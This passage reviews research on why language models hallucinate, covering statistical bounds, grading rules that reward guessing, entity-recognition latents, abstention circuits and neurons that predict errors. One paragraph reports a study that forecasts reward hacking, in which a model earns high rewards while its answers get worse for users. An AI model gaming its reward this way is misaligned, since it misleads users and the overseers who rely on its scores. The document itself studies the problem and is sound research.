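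Researchers have made a few real forecasts. Barez and colleagues describe work by Snell and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned small models on a task by training them further on examples of it. Fine-tuning made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. The researchers fitted a curve to how far the threshold for the ability moved with the amount of fine-tuning data. They could use this "emergence law" to predict from small models whether an ability would have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

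That range is useful but smaller than the tenfold step between the two PaLM models in the Word in Context example. The method also requires a known task and examples to train on, so it cannot predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. It does not identify the mechanism that will produce the behaviour it forecasts.

Biderman and colleagues addressed the narrower problem of forecasting whether a model will memorise a particular passage, before the model is fully trained. They based their forecasts on smaller models and on early checkpoints of the same model. They argue that avoiding missed passages matters most, because a developer who misses one pays for a full training run and gets a model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial.

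Any forecast also has to allow for chance differences between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) compared runs that were identical except for their random seeds and found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages, but a few runs differed a lot from the rest. In the BERT experiments, the attention pattern formed at a consistent time in all three runs, but afterwards it was less stable in some than in others. A forecast based on a single run may therefore be about right in most cases but badly wrong in a few.

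There is less evidence about transitions after pretraining. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a shift from procedural to strategic planning in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs more than others. Such a shift need not be abrupt. Barez and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Abahana and colleagues of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high rewards while its answers get worse for users. The study predicted reward hacking from measurements such as the variety of the model's outputs and how far training had moved it. The prediction had an AUC of 0.82, meaning that 82% of the time, a randomly chosen case that later showed reward hacking would get a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case that did not. Predicting reward hacking before it appears is useful, but the prediction does not identify the circuit that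 changed.

Activations may provide earlier signals during fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues review work on "persona vectors", in which researchers found directions in activation space for traits such as flattery and a tendency to hallucinate. Changes in these traits during fine-tuning correlated with movement along the corresponding direction. Before fine-tuning began, the researchers could also flag training examples likely to increase a trait by measuring how strongly the examples pointed along its direction. However, they had to name the trait in advance, which is also the main limitation of the emergence law.

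## Why training makes models guess

Persona vectors can track a model's tendency to hallucinate, but they do not explain why training produces it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical explanation that does not depend on the model's internals. The paper argues that pretraining makes a model produce some false statements even if all its training text is true. Post-training, which turns this base model into an assistant, could teach it to abstain instead, but the usual tests reward guessing.

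### Generating statements and judging them

Generating only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues use the language model as a classifier. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones. Half of the classifier's test consists of true statements drawn from the same source as the training text, and the other half of false statements drawn evenly from E. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Then

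err ≥ 2 err_class − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_class is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training distribution above it.

The factor of 2 comes from the two mistakes a classifier can make. If it accepts a false statement, that statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. If it rejects true statements, the argument depends on calibration. Suppose 30% of the training distribution lies below the threshold. A calibrated model also puts 30% of its output there. It gives each valid statement in that region a probability of at most 1/|E|, so if false statements greatly outnumber valid ones, nearly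 all of that 30% must be false.

The bound also applies to question answering, where |V| is the largest number of valid answers to any question and |E| is the smallest number of false ones. For example, a model that has learned nothing about birthdays might give each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and gets half the test wrong. If the training text never contains the answer "I don't know", the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often a random date is wrong.

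A model that always abstains makes no errors, and the bound is consistent with this. The model assigns all of its probability to outputs above the threshold, and the training distribution assigns them none, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero.

Pretraining tends to rule out such a model because it pushes δ towards zero. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the steepness of the pretraining loss as all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together. If δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, and a flexible enough model should learn it. Even the model with the random dates is calibrated in this weak sense. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

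### Facts that appear once

Some facts, such as the answer to a sum, follow from rules, but others are arbitrary and can't be inferred from patterns in the training text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala) had already shown that a calibrated model must hallucinate on some arbitrary facts. The 2025 paper extends this result to questions and abstentions.

The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others. If the training text never answers a question, the trained model cannot depend on that answer, so the proof can treat the answer as if it were drawn after training. Whatever the classifier does with such a question, it will be wrong half the time on average. Doubling that gives an error rate close to the share of questions whose answers the model has never seen.

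Nobody can count unseen facts directly, but there is a standard estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Remove one of the *N* training examples at random. Its fact is missing from the rest exactly when it appeared only once. The share of examples whose fact appears once, called the singleton rate *sr*, therefore estimates the chance that the next fact will be new. With at least 99% probability,

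err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The correction for the number of wrong dates is only 2/364, or 0.5%. The correction for sample size matters more. The guaranteed minimum error rate is 18% with 100 million examples and under 8% with a million, and there is no guaranteed minimum with 10,000. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate would be at most about 20.1% with 100 million examples, so the bound is nearly tight for large datasets.

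The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. If 200 statements each give a different person's birthday and another 800 cover 50 celebrities, the rate is 20%, although 80% of the people appear only once. The model may have memorised all 200 of those birthdays, but they still matter because they indicate how many other people's birthdays the text never mentions.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which varying the share of new facts changed the hallucination rate as the theory predicts. According to *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated models by giving some training examples extra weight, which cut hallucinations by up to 40%. The same paper finds that differentially private training, which limits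 how much a model can learn from any one record, also harms calibration but increases hallucinations. High miscalibration (a large δ) removes the theory's guarantee that a model will make errors, but the model may still make them.

Models also make errors when they are badly suited to a task, not only when they lack facts. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues assume the two models had similar training data and attribute the difference to R1 being a better model for the task.

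### Scoring rules that reward a guess

The second half of the argument is that tests reward guessing. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. A random guess at someone's birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, compared with zero for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, may give an abstention a lower score than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

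They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold given in the instructions. If *c* is the probability that the answer is right, its expected score is

c − (1 − c) t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when *c* is above *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which appears to be a slip.) A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering and 0 from abstaining. At 90% confidence, it can expect 0.6 from answering. Because the instructions give the threshold, testers can change it and check whether the model abstains when it should.

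OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows show the same answers rescored with the proposed penalties. The models were not told of any penalty when they answered.

| SimpleQA, per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 22 |
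| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Abstained | 1 | 52 |
| Score at *t* = 0.5 (penalty 1) | −51 | −4 |
| Score at *t* = 0.75 (penalty 3) | −201 | −56 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher, despite making nearly three times as many errors. With any threshold above about 4%, it scores lower. Both models do worse under these penalties than a model that always abstains, which would score zero.

These figures show how grading can favour a model that guesses, but they do not show that grading made o4-mini guess. Because benchmarks do not change a model's weights, they affect hallucination only if developers choose training methods that raise benchmark scores, or use the same right-or-wrong rule as a training reward. That is plausible, but the paper is theoretical and does not test it. A direct test would post-train two copies of one base model, one with a penalty for errors and one without, and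 compare how often they abstain on questions neither can answer.

### Objections and the limits of the bound

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, although many writers have concluded that it is always inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate. The inequality still holds for a post-trained model, but post-training can make δ large, and the inequality then no longer requires any errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the paper, Vempala (2025) said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero. The bound therefore cannot explain why a finished chatbot still makes things up, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how models are graded.

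*Innovation* (2026) raises a more technical objection to the 2024 version of the bound, which becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one adds an assumption about how probable those statements are. This might suggest that a large enough corpus could remove hallucination. The 2025 version avoids this difficulty by assuming random, independent answers, so its sample-size correction shrinks as the corpus grows. But real facts are rarely that arbitrary. A surname, for example, is a good clue to a person's nationality.

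Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training text contains no errors and that there is only one way to write each fact. They expect models to make more errors if either assumption is relaxed. A model that can search the web can find some of the facts it lacks, but when the search fails, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess.

Kalai and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues, which found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A developer can therefore reduce errors by making a model say less, so a low hallucination rate alone is not evidence of a better model.

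### The kind of relation in the question

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* that how often a model guesses about people and things it has never encountered varies greatly with the relation in the question, such as that between a star and its constellation or a company and its chief executive. If missing facts and grading were the only causes of guessing, a model might be expected to guess about equally often on all such questions.

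They wrote 200 questions about invented subjects for each of 15 relations. One asked which constellation contains the star "Bolo-03459". Since the right response was always to abstain, they counted any specific answer, such as "Scorpius", as a hallucination. Another language model sorted the responses, and its labels agreed with a manual check of 200 of them.

They measured a relation's linearity separately, using real examples. For each pair, such as a real star and its constellation, they took the model's activations for the subject, *s*, and for the object, *o*. They fitted one map for the whole relation on three-quarters of the pairs,

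ô = Ws + b

and tested it on the rest. The linearity score is the average of cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o), which is how much closer the map brings the subject's direction to the object's. In their examples, the score was 0.92 for constellations and 0.62 for chief executives.

In all four models studied, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, hallucination rates were higher for more linear relations. The correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, so linearity accounted for between about a third and 70% of the variation in hallucination rates between relations. Additional checks gave correlations of 0.90 for a model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 for one with 123 billion. Fifteen relations is a small sample, so a correlation of 0.58 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.84.

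Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation gives the model a general method for getting from any subject, even an invented one, to a plausible object. Less linear relations provide no such method, which makes abstaining easier. This fits a second result, on real subjects, that the models' wrong answers were more often of the right type for linear relations (correlations of 0.75 to 0.82). For example, the models might name the wrong country for a linear relation, but were more likely to invent a person for a less linear one. Among the questions the models answered, accuracy was also higher for linear relations, so the same structure may help with facts a model has learned but do harm when it has learned nothing.

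The result is a correlation, and the range of possible answers might also explain it. There are only 88 constellations but a huge number of possible names for a chief executive. A guess from a short list is right more often, so right-or-wrong grading would reward it more. Lu and colleagues found that linearity still helped to predict hallucination after they controlled for how concentrated the possible answers were, but they say their controls do not fully separate the two explanations. A better test would be to change the activations along the fitted map and measure how often the model abstains.

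### Error and abstention rates in 2026

Some benchmarks now penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced one that tests both factual recall and abstention. Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs it, adds one point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with *t* = 0.5. Scores can range from −100 to 100. The best score rose from 33 around April 2026 to 54 in the latest standings, which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads.

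The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If a model's accuracy is also public, we can calculate its percentages of wrong answers and abstentions by subtraction, within rounding. The hallucination rate in the last column is wrong answers divided by the sum of wrong answers and abstentions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
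| GPT-5.5, around April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, latest standings | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy in the latest standings, but when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time instead of abstaining. Its error rate was 15 percentage points lower than GPT-5.5's, with 11 points matched by more correct answers and only 4 by more abstentions. Because the two models come from different companies, the comparison does not measure how either company's training has changed. The questions are difficult, so error rates in ordinary use may be much lower.

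The hallucination rate can be misleading without the accuracy, because a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0%. In Artificial Analysis's standings from around early September, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. OpenAI points out that it may be easier for a small model to recognise its limits, since a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori.

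### From error rates to a single answer

The statistical argument applies to any model that learns a probability distribution over text, whether it is a transformer or a table of word counts. It can therefore predict how common errors will be without identifying the computation that produces a particular error. Suppose a model has never encountered two people, and it declines to give the first person's birthday but invents a date for the second. The singleton rate and the scoring rule are the same for both questions, so they don't explain why the model responded differently.

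The model's activations might not encode that it lacks the second person's birthday, or they might encode this without it affecting the output, as with the correct answers that probes recovered when models responded wrongly. Both failures produce the same invented date but would need different remedies. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) is one recent attempt to find the step inside a model at which missing knowledge leads to a confident answer.

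## Features that mark an entity as known or unknown

A model might decline to give one person's birthday but invent another's because the second name seems familiar. This could happen if the model answers whenever it recognises a name. Researchers have found latents that track recognition and have used them to make models abstain or invent answers. Later experiments cast doubt on how much models normally rely on those latents.

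### Latents for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested what Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters knew about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest. A lucky guess could put an entity in the wrong group, but they needed only a rough division.

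They then applied the Gemma Scope SAEs to the activations at the last token of each name. For every latent they calculated

s = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

A latent for unknown entities has a large negative value of *s*. Each latent was ranked by its weakest score across the four types of entity, to find latents that track recognition in general. A latent that separates known from unknown films well but does badly on songs would therefore rank low. Latents that fired on more than 2% of random tokens were excluded. The best latents were in the middle layers.

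In the 2-billion-parameter model, the top latent for known entities fires on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the top latent for unknown entities fires on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested both latents on 800 entities that were not used to select them. Given one known and one unknown entity, the known-entity latent ranked them correctly about 87% of the time and the unknown-entity latent about 75% of the time.

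### Steering a model to abstain or invent

Ferrando and colleagues next tested whether the latents affect whether the chat version of the model declines to answer. They added a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector.

The unmodified 2-billion-parameter model declined some of 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made it decline almost all of them, and also made it decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced abstentions only slightly, but it led the model to invent an answer to a question it normally declined, about a nonexistent basketball player named Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

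In another experiment, researchers changed the weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown-entity direction, and abstentions fell sharply. This is better evidence than steering that the model uses the direction, because it does not push the activations to unusually large values. However, the direction may also carry information unrelated to names.

The SAEs were trained on the base model, yet their latents affected whether the chat model abstained. Chat training may therefore have connected an existing recognition signal to abstention instead of creating a new one.

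Recognition also seems to affect how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads in the later layers copy facts from the name to the position where the answer begins, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced their attention to known names, while steering with the known-entity latent increased it. False familiarity could therefore both stop the model from abstaining and make these heads extract a fact from a name for which the model has no stored facts.

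The model was worse at reporting whether it recognised a name. When Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it was sure it knew a given entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Steering with the latents shifted this answer in the expected direction, though the known-entity latent had only a slight effect.

### Abstention as the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to find a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that distinguishes known from unknown entities. A group of latents that leads to a "can't answer" reply is active by default. When a question mentions Michael Jordan, latents for known entities suppress this group and the model answers. The group stays active for Michael Batkin, an invented person, so the model declines to answer.

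In a simplified form, the activation of the "can't answer" group is

c = ReLU(d − kr)

where *d* is its default input, *r* is how strongly the known-entity latents respond to the name, and *k* is how strongly they suppress the group. Suppose *d* and *k* are both 1. An unfamiliar name with r = 0 gives c = 1, and the model abstains. Any name with *r* of at least 1 gives c = 0, and the model answers. The formula has no term for whether the model can recall the particular fact in the question.

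The circuit therefore fails when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named one he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even though the model did not know the answer.

This is a plausible explanation of one error, but it does not show how common such errors are. Lindsey and colleagues say their case studies are evidence that a mechanism operates in particular contexts, but that they cannot guarantee it operates elsewhere. They also call the cases a biased sample, because they could only present mechanisms that their tools could reveal.

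### Steering beyond the natural range

A direction that makes a model abstain when added may not be the reason the model normally abstains, because adding a very large amount of it could affect parts of the model that ordinary activations never reach. Che and Li tested this on the two latents in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

They first repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, and abstentions rose from 33% to 79%. Ferrando and colleagues had counted abstentions by searching for stock phrases. On the same steered replies, that method gives an abstention rate of 92%, presumably because some replies contain a stock phrase but answer anyway.

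Steering raised the unknown-entity latent at the last token of the name from a median of about 5 to about 118. Without steering, the latent's highest value on another 400 questions was about 32. Che and Li therefore set the latent to chosen values at that token and left the other tokens unchanged.

| Value of the unknown-entity latent | Abstentions |
|---|---|
| Unchanged (median about 5) | 37.0% |
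| 15.5, near the top of its natural range | 38.5% |
| 118, as in the steering experiment | 49.0% |

The rise of 1.5 percentage points at the natural value could easily be due to chance. Even the extreme value raised abstentions by only 12 points, compared with 46 in the steering experiment. The experiments used different questions from the same pool, but the main difference was that steering was also applied to the tokens after the name. Most of its effect therefore seems to come from those later tokens.

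Che and Li tested the known-entity latent with pairs of names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name than with the rare one. Copying the whole residual stream at the name's last token from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the latent's value did not improve accuracy. The information that improved the model's answers was therefore in the residual stream at that token, but not in this latent.

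### Exchanging values between prompts

Che and Li also paired questions about known and unknown entities and exchanged the value of a latent or direction between them. "Installation" copies the value from the unknown-entity question into the known-entity one. Its score is

installation = increase in abstention ÷ natural gap in abstention

where the natural gap is how much more often the model abstains on unknown entities. "Removal" copies the value the other way and measures how much of the gap disappears. "Rescue" first disrupts an earlier layer so that the model abstains less, then restores the value later and measures how much abstention returns. A score of 1 means that the intervention accounts for the whole effect.

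They applied the tests to the two latents and to directions found by subtracting the average activations for known entities from those for unknown ones. For comparison, they also tested a set of 147 latents involved in subject-verb agreement in a small Pythia model, where the outcome is the choice of verb.

| What they exchanged | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
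| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Average-difference direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Average-difference direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 agreement latents, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The agreement latents show that a feature can do well on all three tests, but neither entity latent comes close to doing so. However, the natural gap in Gemma was only 41 questions out of 148, so the entity latents' scores correspond to net changes of two to eight questions. None of these scores differs reliably from zero, and the tests could have missed a modest effect.

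The average-difference directions suggest that abstention depends on more than one signal. If either of two signals is enough to make a model abstain, adding one causes abstention, but removing one changes nothing because the other remains. If the model needs both, removing one prevents abstention, but adding one is not enough. Gemma's results look more like those of a model that needs both signals. Llama's look more like those of a model that needs only one, except that restoring one signal should then have brought back most of the abstention, and it brought back only 26%.

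These results do not fully contradict the earlier experiment, in which blocking the unknown-entity direction throughout the model greatly reduced abstentions, because Che and Li made their exchanges at a single layer and token. As a check, they tested a direction for refusing on instruction. Removing it at one place reduced refusals by 6 percentage points, while removing it everywhere reduced them by 45. The unknown-entity latent may similarly have little effect at any one place but matter across many. It is good evidence of what the model recognises and an effective way to steer it, but its activity at the name is probably not the main cause of abstention.

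Other tests also suggest that detecting an unknown entity is separate from controlling the model's response to it. Che and Li cite Galeone and colleagues, who found that the direction that detects invented entities could differ from the one that steers refusal. They also cite Vicentino's replication on a Qwen model, in which steering a single latent did not improve the model's calibration and ablating several latents increased hallucinations.

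### Searching for the components behind the decision

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* looks for the attention heads and MLPs that affect a model's choice to answer or abstain. The study covers ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its questions include open questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, and multi-step questions that are missing a needed document.

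The researchers divided the vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention and all other tokens. They then measured the margin between the highest score in each group just before the model writes its first token:

Δ = z_answer − z_abstain

A positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer, and the sign of the margin matched what the models wrote in 97.6% of cases. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so the most likely answering token was e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as the most likely abstaining token. Because every sublayer adds to the residual stream, the margin is approximately a constant plus one contribution from each head and MLP.

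To find the important components, the researchers put an adjustable gate on each one and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They repeated the training once while pushing all the gates to close and once while pushing them all to open. They labelled components "commitment-promoting" if their gates stayed open despite the push to close, and "abstention-promoting" if their gates stayed closed despite the push to open. Together, the two groups made up 2% to 12% of a model's components.

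Components that promoted commitment tended to come earlier in the network. On unanswerable questions, the running total of their contributions and those of the other components favoured answering until about 80% of the way through the layers. The total then dropped sharply when the model abstained, but kept rising for a while when the model answered. The researchers conclude that models hallucinate on such questions because the correction comes late and is often too weak.

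The labels are misleading because the gates sort components by whether they help distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, not by whether they push towards an answer. Removing the commitment-promoting components caused far more switches from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than from answering to abstaining (3.4%), the opposite of what their label implies. It also made the margin much worse at separating the two kinds of question.

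Strengthening the abstention-promoting components by up to three times reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. The average of the two error rates barely changed, so the models abstained more often but were no better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

The circuit was more useful as a source of information about whether to answer. A small classifier given the contributions of the circuit's components was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own margins. A classifier given the same number of other components did no better than the margins. But one given whole activation vectors was right 79% of the time, so locating the circuit added only two percentage points.

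None of these questions depends mainly on whether the model recognises a name. The study also excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when a real person's birthday is. It is evidence that models can answer despite internal signs that they should not, but does not show that the known-entity latents feed into this circuit.

### A different default in Qwen

Not every model seems to abstain by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked three small models 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 questions, all from the last group. It answered all 153 obscure questions and got 102 of them wrong. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default and abstains only when something triggers it, apparently a sign that the question is about a recent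 event.

A sparse autoencoder gave this view some support. One latent fired on every refusal and on about half of the wrong answers, and its direction promoted words that begin a refusal. No comparable latent marked the wrong answers, but the autoencoder explained only half the variance and could have missed one.

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a model abstains or answers by default, because a model that abstains unless it recognises a name would give the same replies as one that answers unless it finds the name unfamiliar. Kazei groups Gemma 2 with Claude 3.5 Haiku as a model that abstains by default, but Gemma's steering results are mixed. If Gemma abstained by default, strengthening recognition should have removed most abstentions, yet it removed only a few.

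Kazei's steering experiments also show that the wording of a reply is a poor measure of abstention. On questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, steering it towards refusal made 97% of replies open with a typical refusal word such as "As", but only 30% ended as refusals. Forcing the model to begin with the same word, without changing its activations, had about the same effect. The steering direction seems to control how a reply begins more than whether the model answers. Steering the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers, while 93% of correct answers stayed correct.

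The same study examined whether probes that predict correct answers are really predicting refusals. This is a risk because a refusal counts as not correct. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about named subjects, Llama 3.2 3B declined 63% of the questions. A probe on its activations predicted correctness 24.9 percentage points better than the best classifier that saw only the question. After Kazei removed the refusals, the advantage was 20.8 points. Refusals therefore accounted for

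(24.9 − 20.8) / 24.9 ≈ 17%

of the probe's advantage, and the figure was about the same on a second dataset. Most of the probe's advantage came from separating right answers from wrong ones among the questions that Llama attempted.

The probe on Qwen3-1.7B had an advantage of only 4.4 points on PopQA. Removing refusals hardly changed this, because the model declined fewer than 2% of the questions. Its activations indicated more clearly whether it would refuse than whether an answer would be right. Size does not seem to explain the difference from the Llama model, since Qwen3-4B is larger than that model and its probe had an advantage of just 5.8 points. Kazei suspects that the difference comes from Llama's post-training, which included refusals for questions that the model had confidently answered wrongly. The experiment did not isolate this cause. An automated check also flagged wrong reference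 answers or false premises in 22 of the 400 unverified questions about recent events.

### Entity cells

The latents show whether a name is familiar, but not how the model identifies whose name it is. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that identify the entity. They call these neurons entity cells, after the idea in neuroscience that one brain cell might represent one's grandmother.

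They took 200 popular entities and wrote several prompts about each, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each neuron they measured the activation at the name's last token, in standard deviations from its average on unrelated prompts. They ranked the neurons by

S = (mean activation)² / (standard deviation across the entity's prompts)

The score favours neurons that respond strongly and consistently. A neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, but with a standard deviation of 5 it would score 20. The score does not measure whether the neuron also responds to other entities, so Yona and colleagues tested that by intervention.

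The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, where the top neuron for 99% of the entities was in the first six layers. Multiplying the activation of the Obama neuron by −3 cut the model's recall of facts about Barack Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, on a scale based partly on its performance with unfamiliar names. Its recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. In similar tests, altering each of the 200 neurons caused a substantial loss of recall specific to the matching entity in 131 cases.

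They also tried to supply an entity missing from the prompt by replacing its name with "X", giving the "X" the average activations of many entities, and activating the missing entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the start of the right answer was then among the model's five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the average activations alone or for another entity's neuron. A single neuron was enough for 41 of 79 entities.

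This is strong evidence that some neurons can control access to facts about one entity. It is weaker evidence about ordinary recall, since multiplying by −3 reverses a neuron's normal effect instead of removing it. Yona and colleagues also chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which could have inflated the success rate. The same search found early-layer neurons in six other models, but intervening on them had weaker and less consistent effects.

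Entity cells might provide the input that known-entity latents respond to. If so, a less familiar name that partly activated a famous name's cell could seem familiar to the model, but nobody has tested that link. The two kinds of unit also differ on misspellings, since Qwen's Obama neuron still responded to most misspelled versions of his name, while Gemma's unknown-entity latent fired on "Michael Joordan".

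### Errors beyond false familiarity

The recognition account best explains errors when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact, and is weaker for errors about well-known entities. Qwen3-1.7B got 54 of Kazei's 143 questions about well-known entities wrong and declined none of them. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known once the model got just two facts about it right, so a latent that matches their label does not indicate which other facts the model lacks.

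A different latent may help with this problem. It predicts errors at a token just before the reply, after the model has read the whole question. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, it ranked a correct answer and an error in the right order about 73% of the time. It also fires on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information. The latent is useful evidence of uncertainty, but it misses many errors.

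The recognition signal for a name cannot distinguish true claims from invented ones in a long answer, such as a biography with twenty claims about one person. The abstention experiments provide little evidence on this because their replies were short. Che and Li allowed at most 32 tokens in their exchange experiments, and Kazei allowed 64. Recognition also does not explain most mistakes in reasoning. A model that miscounts the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", for example, has all the information it needs in the question.

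Researchers also do not know why recognition misfires on one name and not another. Perhaps the known-entity latents respond to how often a name appears in the training text, while recall depends on how often the particular fact appears. Researchers could test this in a model with public training data by comparing two groups of names that appear equally often but with different numbers of facts. If name frequency alone drives recognition, the latents should respond equally to both groups, and the model should invent more answers about the names with fewer facts.

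## Neurons said to predict hallucination

Known-entity latents respond to a name, so they explain little about errors unrelated to familiarity. A more general approach is to compare a model's right and wrong answers and look for neurons whose activity differs between them. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this in six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and reported that fewer than one neuron in a thousand is enough to predict hallucinations. Later studies confirmed that neurons can predict errors, but cast doubt on whether the selected neurons are special or cause the errors.

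### Selecting the neurons

Gao and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, took questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, and sampled ten replies to each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time, never declining to answer. Another model, GPT-4o, marked the words that state the answer, so that phrases such as "The answer is" would not affect the comparison.

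They measured the contribution of neuron *j* at each token as

CETTⱼ = |zⱼwⱼ| / |h|

where zⱼ is the neuron's activation, wⱼ is the vector it writes to the stream per unit of activation, and *h* is the output of the whole MLP. A classifier then used the averages for all the neurons to distinguish the answer words of wrong replies from everything else. An L1 penalty pushed most of its weights to zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons that kept a positive weight H-neurons.

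About nine of Llama-3.1-8B's roughly 459,000 neurons were H-neurons. The table shows the classifier's accuracy, with the accuracy from the same number of random neurons in brackets. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong replies, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | H-neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 35 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
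| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 1 | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
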